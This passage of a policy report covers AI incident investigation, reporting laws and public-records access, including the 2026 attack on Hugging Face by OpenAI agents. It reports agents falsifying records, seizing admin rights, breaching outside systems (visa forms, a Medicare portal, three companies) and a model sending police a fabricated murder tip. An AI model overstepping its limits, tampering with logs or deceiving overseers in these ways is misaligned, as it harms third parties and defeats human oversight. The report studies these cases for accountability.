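The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. They used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, a figure also given in Perrigo (2026), *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*. OpenAI raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Few newsrooms or NGOs could afford this, so a right to see an agent's logs may be of little use without the computing power to analyse them.

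The AI agents worked quickly but made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Together they wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. The investigators checked what they could but often had to accept the agents' conclusions. They believe a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

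The analysis made this worse by relying on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case described a deceptive step without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. An obvious check would be to have another developer's model read a sample of the same transcripts, although OpenAI might object to sending its secrets to a competitor.

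### Keeping logs out of the system's reach

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of the records in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts, though every case they found was small and easy to spot. They saw no successful attempt to delete or rewrite messages on the board, and thought it unlikely that anyone had materially altered their copy, but they could not rule it out. Agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored the messages by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy.

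A log is much stronger evidence if the system it describes cannot change it. Rather than rely on the agent's own report, separate software can record each action as it happens and send the entry to storage where the agent has no permission to edit or delete anything. The organisation should protect this storage with different passwords and accounts, since an agent that takes over one system may try the same credentials elsewhere. The draft international standard has a section on monitoring the logging software itself for anomalies. Such monitoring could reveal a sudden gap in the entries.

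These measures protect the log from the system but not from the organisation that runs it. An official at the benefits office might also want to remove an entry. To guard against this, the office could send the national audit office a hash of each day's entries every evening, much as a developer can use a hash to commit to one version of a model. This would expose later changes without giving the audit office any personal data. But a hash can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it, or that nobody removed entries before the hash was made.

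To catch that, an investigator needs a record that somebody else keeps. Hugging Face had one. According to The Decoder, the company's own analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and OpenAI's agents would have had to tamper with evidence at both companies to hide them all. In the benefits case, the claimants' letters serve as the separate record.

### Who set the terms

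Critics objected that OpenAI had decided what the investigators could examine. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards that agents had been using in training since May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The questions did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, whether the safeguards had worked or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would. Some critics refused to call the investigation independent, because OpenAI could remove material from the report and decline to invite the same people again. They wanted investigators to have powers closer to those of the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

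OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report except the investigators' description of the general scope and terms of their work. The investigators' private report to the company had quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations, and the investigators paraphrased others. They stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers have to take their word for this, but they know more than they would if the cuts had not been disclosed.

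The investigators call the exercise "an excellent precedent". They were not paid, and they credit OpenAI with sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts, answering questions during a very busy period and supplying more data when the investigators pointed out gaps. They acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

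The public learned more from the outside report than from OpenAI's own. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what was already known and left the most pressing questions unanswered, while the outside report revealed far more about the agents' behaviour. That is one commentator's judgement, but it supports the investigators' claim that even restricted access was worth having. The critics are still right that OpenAI was in charge, since the extra visits that corrected a serious flaw in the data took place because OpenAI chose to offer them.

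Before this investigation began, METR had listed what a full investigation would need. The table compares that list, as reported by The Decoder, with what the investigators got.

| What a full investigation needs | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not to the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
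| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None; the causes in training were out of scope |
| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | None |

METR estimates that an investigation on this scale could take weeks or months, and accepts that a narrower one can give the public basic facts sooner. The six days at OpenAI produced a detailed account of what the agents did and what they wrote about their reasons. Most of the missing items would explain why the models behaved this way and whether they would do it again, which transcripts alone cannot establish. METR's later agreement to examine one of OpenAI's large training runs may provide some of this information, but it also depends on OpenAI's consent.

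## Incident reports: what must be reported, to whom and how fast

Unlike an automatic log, an incident report exists only if someone notices an event, decides that it counts as an incident and tells an outsider. Whether outsiders hear of an event without asking depends largely on how the law defines the events that developers must report.

### What counts as an incident

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks its limits, and a near miss is one in which it almost does. If the benefits office's document-collecting agent emails the woman's employer without approval, mentioning the investigation, and she loses her job, that is an incident. If a filter blocks the email, it is a near miss. If the email goes out but the employer never opens it, the agent has broken its limits without harming anyone, and definitions differ on whether that counts as an incident.

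*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions of an AI incident in use. The definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose wording many others borrow, requires actual harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, also accepts "near harm". Laws mostly use narrower terms.

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition does not cover near misses.

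California's SB 53 uses "critical safety incident", which covers four events:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the bar for such a risk at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
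- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

Only the last of these can happen before anyone is hurt. New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition.

The US government introduced the term "control incident" in October 2026, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published by its standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA). "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for advanced AI. A control incident occurs when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the rules or safeguards its operator set to limit the task or keep humans in charge. An event can count even if it harms nobody and happens entirely inside the developer's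 own computers. A control near miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. If an agent obeys instructions that a criminal hid in a web page, that is not primarily a control incident. NIST has likewise proposed separating attacks on AI systems from harm that the systems cause through misuse or malfunction.

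### Who must hear about it, and by when

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Must the developer publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incident | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some developers | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | No |
| EU AI Act, most advanced general-purpose models | Serious incident | AI Office | "Without undue delay" | No |
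| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | No, but the state issues a yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | State office | 72 hours | No |
| US federal guidance | Control incident or near miss | NIST, NSA and CISA | None that binds | No, but the guidance recommends sharing information publicly |

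The first row will have little practical effect until the EU's high-risk duties start in December 2027. Under the second, developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice have two days to report disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The first report can be short, because the developer sends updates later and has 60 days after resolving the incident to submit a final version.

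The federal position is confusing because officials have described reporting as both mandatory and voluntary. In October, the White House's new AI task force said that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process. The next day the three agencies published their voluntary guidance. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such events.

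Older laws cover some consequences of AI incidents. Companies listed on a US stock exchange have four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they judge it important to investors (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). All 50 states also require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. A separate federal rule would give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment (SC Media, 2026, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*). The rule was still awaiting White House review in November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

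None of these laws is about how a model behaves, so a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if no data leaked, no investor lost money and no customer was harmed.

### What the rules would have caught in 2026

Nobody died or was injured in the 2026 Hugging Face attack, so only California's deception clause could have applied. State officials said the attack did not meet the threshold for reporting, according to Zaheed Kara's GovAI policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

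OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the attack. Fischer and Presta doubt that it had to, because the attack arguably caused none of the four kinds of harm listed in the AI Act. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI did have to report this attack but warns that future incidents may not be reportable. In response to the notification, the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and began looking into the attack.

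In the second event, Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department had not processed any of them when Anthropic discovered and reported them.

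On 18 July another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that it reached a site about unsolved murders and sent the police a made-up tip. The model wrote that it had seen someone matching the description, although the page did not describe the killer. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

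In June, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. The government learned of the breach in September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

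The table applies each definition to these events and to the benefits system. The entries are interpretations, not official rulings, apart from the California officials' view of the Hugging Face attack.

| Event | EU serious incident | California and New York critical safety incident | US control incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Disputed | No, according to California officials | Yes |
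| 20 visa applications | Probably not | No | Probably |
| False police tip | Probably not | No | Arguable |
| Medicare portal breach | Doubtful | No | Probably |
| Extra investigations in the woman's district | Possibly, from December 2027 | No | No |

Fischer and Presta likewise find that no case of an agent escaping its limits has clearly met the American states' definition. The federal definition fits most of the events, but it is the only one in the table that carries no legal duty.

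Hoefer considers the visa applications close to a textbook control incident, since the model was instructed to stay in a practice environment. The police tip is harder to classify. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model had orders not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The federal definition includes implicit rules, and a reasonable person would think these included not inventing evidence in a murder case. Anthropic could equally reply that the fault lay in its instructions and that a tip caught by a spam filter was not "significant". Because the guidance is voluntary, the developer decides for itself whether the tip counts as an incident.

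### Deadlines start only when somebody notices

Philadelphia's police called the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", but most of that time passed before Anthropic detected the tip in late September. It told the police in early October. A reporting deadline normally runs from discovery, so even New York's 72-hour limit would have shortened the delay by only a few days. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew about the breach for a month, so a 72-hour rule would have made a large difference if the breach had counted as a reportable incident.

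Faster detection depends on better monitoring and on outsiders being able to report problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in cloud services for generative AI, in which people reported 38.3 percent of the failures and automated monitors reported the rest. The federal guidance recommends that developers set up a channel for reports from affected outsiders. It would also help if those outsiders could tell whose agent they were dealing with. The police had no way of knowing that the tip came from an AI model or that the model was Anthropic's.

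### Harm that no single event reveals

The table includes the benefits system because it could harm many people without any event that looks like an incident. Each investigation that finds nothing in the woman's district looks ordinary, and the pattern is visible only in a comparison with other districts.

If the district is a proxy for ethnicity, this could be unlawful discrimination and therefore a breach of fundamental rights under the EU definition. An office that recognised it as a serious incident would have to tell the developer and the authority. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) explains that few organisations would recognise it, because someone first has to list the relevant legal obligations, decide what would breach each one and find signs of a breach in data the developer can see.

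Gomez and colleagues also criticise the EU and California rules for judging incidents one at a time. EU financial law, by contrast, requires banks to assess computer failures together when they have the same root cause. A similar rule for AI would suit a case like that of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which at the peak of one episode produced about 6,700 sexualised images of people without their consent every hour.

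Some harms have no starting date. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A duty to report whenever such users exist would apply permanently and give the regulator no new information. Gomez and colleagues suggest agreeing on a normal level and requiring a report when the rate or severity departs from it, as banks do with losses from fraud. Developers would first have to agree on what to count, because OpenAI and Anthropic currently publish figures for different kinds of harm.

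### How common reporting duties are

Schwab and colleagues also looked for duties to report serious AI incidents in their twenty jurisdictions, which exclude the United States and China. Of their 105 records on the subject, 78 are confirmed absences, meaning they checked for a rule and found none. The other 27 are provisions that require or recommend some kind of reporting.

Half of the jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have none, while France and Germany rely on EU law. The share is lower than the three quarters that the 78 absences might suggest, because one jurisdiction can account for several records.

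An enforceable reporting duty needs a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a penalty for failing to report. Only three of the 27 provisions include both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in the EU AI Act, and the third is a Brazilian rule that gives courts 72 hours to report problems with generative AI to another part of the judiciary. Outside the EU, no developer in the sample has a binding duty to report a serious incident. Australia has only non-binding guidance, so no AI reporting deadline applied when OpenAI was slow to disclose the Medicare breach.

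Some countries use reporting channels that they built for other purposes. India's guidelines route certain AI incidents through its system for reporting cyberattacks, which has a six-hour deadline. The government doesn't have to set up a new office, but the channel's original reporting criteria still apply. If an AI system wrongly denies thousands of people a benefit without leaking data or crashing, the error may never meet those criteria.

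The American state laws cover only developers of frontier models, which leaves different gaps. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) point out that a threshold based on computing power cannot account for what an agent can do with its tools, and that developers of openly downloadable models cannot see how other people use them. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A reporting duty on the original developer alone would miss most incidents involving such a worm, so Matias and Zhang want the duty to cover everyone who supplies or deploys the model.

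### The case for reporting near misses

A developer may see a dangerous event but never learn about the harm that follows. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer could detect the theft within hours, but under California's definition the theft becomes reportable only if it results in death or injury, perhaps months later and in another country. Gomez and colleagues argue for reporting before harm when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely, and when no single party can see both the danger and its results. International health rules already require countries to report a single case of smallpox without waiting to see whether it spreads.

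Near misses also show which safeguards fail often. One visa application could be a fluke, but 20 suggest the model would keep crossing from a practice page to a live one whenever the practice page failed. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action in ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. With enough such reports from several developers, a regulator could work out which precautions make this behaviour less common.

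No jurisdiction in Schwab and colleagues' sample imposes a binding duty to report near misses. The EU's Code of Practice defines the term but leaves the developer to judge whether a near miss seriously undermines its case that the model is safe. Voluntary guidance for South Korea's financial companies is stricter on near misses, since it calls for a report even when there is only a concern that an incident may occur.

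GovAI made seven recommendations in September 2026. The right-hand column of the table adds an example of each problem from that year.

| GovAI's recommendation | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Include near misses | No binding rule clearly covered the visa applications |
| Include training, testing and internal use | The Hugging Face attack, the visa applications and the police tip all began in tests |
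| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed OpenAI's invitation |
| Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer | OpenAI took at least a week to discover that the attacking agents were its own |
| Specify what data developers must keep | The transcripts of the attack lacked the times of individual actions |
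| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia about the Medicare breach |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out and share the lessons | The investigators' questions did not cover whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work |

The recommendation on independent investigation would change the most. A developer's own report tends to cover what the developer thinks went wrong, and the AI Office found OpenAI's report insufficient. But the EU's rules don't require an outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers, so one company can repeat a mistake that another has already reported.

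### Lawsuits, floods of reports and the experience of aviation

A good incident report states what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer warns that a plaintiff or prosecutor would find the same details just as useful. Company lawyers therefore have reason to keep reports vague or to argue that an event need not be reported. Matias and Zhang believe that New York's law gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting altogether.

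Regulators could also receive more reports than they can read. A developer may run thousands of agents at once, and Sidhu and colleagues note that automated monitors already produce so many alerts that checking them burdens the developers' own staff. If a rule required a report for every blocked action, important reports would be hard to find among the trivial ones.

At a NIST workshop in May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warned against deadlines too short for thorough analysis and against treating a reporting duty as a substitute for the ability to respond to incidents. Its slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), also caution against rules that make ordinary exchanges between developers reportable. The forum represents companies that would have to report, but a rushed report can be wrong. A short first notice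 followed by a fuller report, as in the EU's Code, largely addresses the concern about deadlines.

Aviation has dealt with the other problems for decades. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

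The US government then created a confidential reporting system for near misses. Pilots did not trust the regulator that could suspend their licences, so since 1976 NASA has received the reports and removed the names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty for it. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Analysts, many of them former pilots and controllers, screen every report, warn about urgent hazards and process only some of the rest in full. A large volume of reports is therefore manageable if somebody pays experts to sort them. AI regulators could reduce the volume by having developers group related events, so that one report would cover the 20 visa applications.

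Sorting can also discard the wrong cases. Gomez and colleagues developed criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tested them on ten cases. Five met the criteria for escalation and two for an alert, while the other three were discarded. One of those three was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which they had included as a near miss.

Under international aviation rules cited by Gomez and colleagues, countries investigate serious accidents and near misses to learn from them, without assigning blame. In the United States, lawyers cannot use the accident board's conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages, but they can prove the underlying facts in other ways. An AI law could similarly protect a developer's analysis of its own failure while leaving the developer liable for the harm.

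NASA's system is an imperfect model for AI because it mostly protects individuals who could lose their licences, whereas an AI safe harbour would protect large companies. If that protection were too generous, a company could escape the consequences of recklessness by filing a quick report. Flying also became safer for many other reasons, including better aircraft and training, so aviation's safety record does not show how much reporting alone achieved.

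A law can combine penalties with safe harbours by fining companies that stay silent and protecting those that report promptly. India's AI guidelines propose a national incident database where reporting carries no threat of a penalty, but nobody has yet tested whether companies would use it. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. Similarly, in aviation, airlines must report accidents, but pilots can choose whether to report most close calls.

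### What companies disclose on their own

For now, outsiders depend heavily on voluntary disclosure. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, government testers, the companies that agents had broken into and the AI developers themselves. Much of this material is detailed. Anthropic's October report, for example, covered the visa applications, the police tip and cases in which its models exploited flaws in outside servers or got around restrictions on paid data. Anthropic also switched off live internet access for its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour.

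The companies still choose what to disclose and when. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during tests by an outside laboratory. Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public nearly two months later, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. OpenAI apologised to Australia and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation.

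Voluntary disclosure also makes companies hard to compare. A developer that publishes ten incidents may have worse models than one that publishes none, or it may look harder for incidents and be more honest about them. If the press treats the first developer as more dangerous, the second has a reason not to publish. Requiring developers to report incidents under a common definition would reduce this problem, though those with better monitoring would still report more.

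Developers also share information about vulnerabilities and threats through the Frontier Model Forum. This may prevent incidents, but journalists do not see the information. The forum distinguishes this sharing from incident reporting, which it defines as formally notifying a government authority.

### What incident databases can show

Anyone can search the public databases, which draw mostly on news stories. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. An OECD monitor scans reputable news media. The AI Incident Database and a third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, accept reports from the public.

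It is tempting to conclude that AI became 55 percent more dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a count of incidents mixes three things: how readily people report them, how much people use AI, and how often each use causes harm. If the use of AI had doubled between the two years and reporting habits had stayed the same, a 55 percent rise in incidents would mean that harm per use had fallen by about 22 percent:

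1.55 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.78

If journalists had instead become more interested in AI failures, the harm might not have changed. Usage figures for most AI systems are not public, so researchers often cannot tell these explanations apart.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when US users raised the subject. They searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 2024 entries each described one person, while the 2025 entries included six individual cases, three safety tests and three broader accounts, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Counting people rather than entries raised the 2025 total to between 10,014 and 110,025. The number of entries grew sixfold from 2024 to 2025, but the estimated number of cases grew at least five-thousandfold, mainly because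 a few entries each covered thousands of people.

The databases differ on what counts as one incident. The visa applications could count as one incident or 20, and the Hugging Face attack could count as one or about 700, one for each agent that took part. Counts by type of harm are also unreliable. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to all its entries.

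News reports cover sudden, dramatic events described in English more often than slow or widespread harm. A kind of harm may therefore have a low count only because reporters have not looked for it. The number of genuine entries is more useful as a minimum, because the true number of cases cannot be lower. A journalist investigating the benefits office could also search the entries for similar systems elsewhere and see how their failures came to light.

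Mandatory reports could eventually fill some of the gaps, but under current rules they won't do so for the public. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU reports go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them. The benefits system would probably enter a public database only after the journalist had published a story about it.

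## Information obtained on demand: regulators' powers, public-records requests and court orders

The journalist can demand the benefits office's records without waiting for it to report a problem. Compelled disclosure means that an outsider has a legal right to information, and the organisation holding it must hand it over or justify a refusal. Much of what outsiders get is internal material, such as code, test results and emails. It can be hard to read, but it is often better evidence than a model card or an incident report because staff didn't write it for outsiders.

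The organisation still has some control over what it discloses. Its own staff search the files, decide which documents the demand covers and propose redactions. If a regulator asks new questions, the company's lawyers can draft the answers as carefully as they would a press release.

Four kinds of legal demand reach different organisations:

| | Regulator's request | Public-records request | Court-ordered disclosure | Individual's access right |
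|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | An authority with the necessary powers | Usually anyone | A party to a lawsuit | The person the data concern |
| Whom it reaches | Public and private organisations in the authority's remit | Public bodies | The other party, and sometimes third parties | Most organisations that hold the person's data |
| What it produces | Documents, data and answers | Existing documents | Documents and testimony relevant to the dispute | A copy of the data and some explanation |
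| Who sees the result | The authority | The requester, who can publish it | The parties, or only their lawyers and experts | The person, who can pass it on |

### What EU regulators can demand

Developers of general-purpose models must give the European Commission, on request, the documentation that the AI Act makes them keep and any other information it needs to judge their compliance. Under Article 91 of the Act, each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, a deadline and the possible fines. The Commission's scientific panel of 60 independent experts can ask the Commission to send a request.

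Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Commission's power to compel answers as the first of three powers of increasing strength. The second is to evaluate the model itself, and the third is to require changes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) confirms that the Commission can compel answers before it opens formal proceedings.

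The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum fine for failing to answer a request for information as for refusing access to a model. The limit is 3 percent of turnover, or €600 million, for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. A company with a turnover of €50 million is instead subject to the fixed limit of €15 million, nearly a third of its turnover. The fines also cover incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, whether deliberate or negligent. This probably matters more, because a developer is more likely to leave something out than to refuse outright, although the Commission has to notice the omission before it can impose a fine.

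Article 77 of the EU AI Act covers public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as an equality body investigating a benefits office. Under the original text, these bodies could demand documentation about certain high-risk systems directly. The amended version, in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 77*, requires them to request it through the market surveillance authority, which must act "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Article 77* page displays the old text under a notice that the law has changed, so it's easy to quote the wrong version.

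Under the new procedure, an equality body doesn't have to argue with the developer, but it must go through an intermediary and has no fixed deadline to rely on. In its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment*, Ireland's human rights commission (IHREC) had asked for changes to EU guidance so that rights bodies could "promptly and effectively obtain, understand and use" the documents. Understanding the documents may be harder than obtaining them. According to Digital Austria's government guide, *Artificial Intelligence*, Article 77 adds a right to information but creates no new bodies, so a small equality office needs to find someone who can read a technical file.

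If the documents are not enough to show whether a high-risk system broke the law, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test. The test could make the comparison the journalist wants, with only the woman's address changed. But the equality body must keep what it obtains confidential, and the duties on high-risk systems that would require most of the documents do not start until December 2027. Each EU country also decides to what extent public authorities can be fined, so the benefits office might face no fine for a bad answer.

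### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers after the summer's attacks by AI agents. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws partly on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

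Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered external evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models.

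By 6 December, five months after the Hugging Face attack, the Commission was still assessing both companies' replies, which the public had not seen. It had not opened formal proceedings, but Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that it was preparing to do so in December or January.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, found legal experts already asking in September how far the EU's powers extend. The companies' best argument runs as follows:

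1. The agents were taking part in tests.
2. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market.
3. The Act therefore imposed no duties that the companies could have breached.

The second premise comes from Article 2(8), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026). Another exemption, Article 2(6) in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), helps the companies less because it covers only models made solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and nobody planned for these agents to reach outside systems.

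The Commission's stronger argument is against the companies' conclusion. Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks that may come from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. A company that already sells such models could therefore have breached the article by failing to assess the risks of its own testing. People familiar with the inquiry gave Bloomberg a similar argument. If the companies' reading is accepted, the Commission will have little power over the period when developers know least about what a new model can do.

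Staffing is another constraint. Of the 140 staff at the European Commission's AI Office, 40 work on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). They have to read the replies of several companies that each employ thousands of people.

Journalists and NGOs cannot use Article 91. They can submit complaints through an online tool described in the Commission's announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, but the Commission decides whether to act on them. They mostly rely on public-records laws to get documents they can publish.

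### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model much like the one in the benefits example. It turned 315 pieces of information about each of the city's 30,000 or so welfare recipients into a risk score between 0 and 1. Each year, on average, the city investigated the 1,000 people with the highest scores. Some had to hand over bank statements, and investigators searched the homes of others.

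The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, working with WIRED, obtained a trained model from Rotterdam through public-records requests, according to its *Methodology*. It had asked governments across Europe for material on similar systems, and Rotterdam was the only one of the dozens of cities it contacted that released a trained model.

| Material | What happened |
|---|---|
| Training code, list of variables and their importance, performance evaluations, staff handbook | Released after the first request |
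| Descriptions of the variables, and the trained model | Released during a further year of negotiation |
| Training data | Refused on privacy grounds, then disclosed by accident |
| Data on whether people with high scores had broken the rules | Refused on privacy grounds |

The city sent charts of the training data in a web file whose code accidentally included the real records, without names or postcodes. The reporters stored the data securely and decided to delete it after publication.

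With the model and the data, they could run the test the journalist would like to run on the benefits system. They made two copies of the records, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and compared each person's two scores. They repeated this for the other variables and checked the results on artificial records in case the training data had distorted them.

The model gave higher scores to women, parents, young people, people with money problems and people who spoke poor Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selection by language to be indirect discrimination based on origin. The city's own evaluation had found the model only 50 percent more accurate than choosing people at random, so if random checks found a violation in 10 cases out of 100, the model would find about 15. Margaret Mitchell, who helped invent the model card, looked at another of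 the city's performance measures and called the model "essentially random guessing".

The code also contained a program to check whether the model flagged too many people of one gender, age group or district. Rotterdam confirmed that nobody had used the program, which the city would probably not have volunteered in a model card.

The city withheld the results of its investigations, so the reporters could not calculate how many in each group found nothing. They could show that being a woman raised a score, but not whether flagged women had broken the rules more or less often than men. The training data also came from people the city had already investigated, who were not typical of welfare recipients.

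Reporters took nearly two years to get the material. Rotterdam had stopped using the model almost two years before the story appeared in March 2023. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it stopped after its own assessments found bias it could not remove. WIRED's account, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, attributes the decision to outside auditors, who found that residents could not tell whether the model had flagged them. Both the city's assessments and the outside audit may have contributed, but the reporters' investigation came too late to have caused the decision.

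### Source code in France and Spain

France's family-benefits agency, CNAF, has scored recipients since 2010 to decide whom to check. La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group, asked for the scoring system's source code. The agency handed over two older versions, used between 2010 and 2018, but refused to release the current one, arguing that people could use it to avoid checks.

The group published them in November 2023, after more than a year of campaigning. It calculated scores for typical recipients and found that having a low income, being unemployed, living in a poor area and working while on a disability benefit all raised the score. In October 2024, fifteen organisations challenged the system in France's highest administrative court. But the code they had was at least five years out of date, and the agency could reply that it had since changed the formula.

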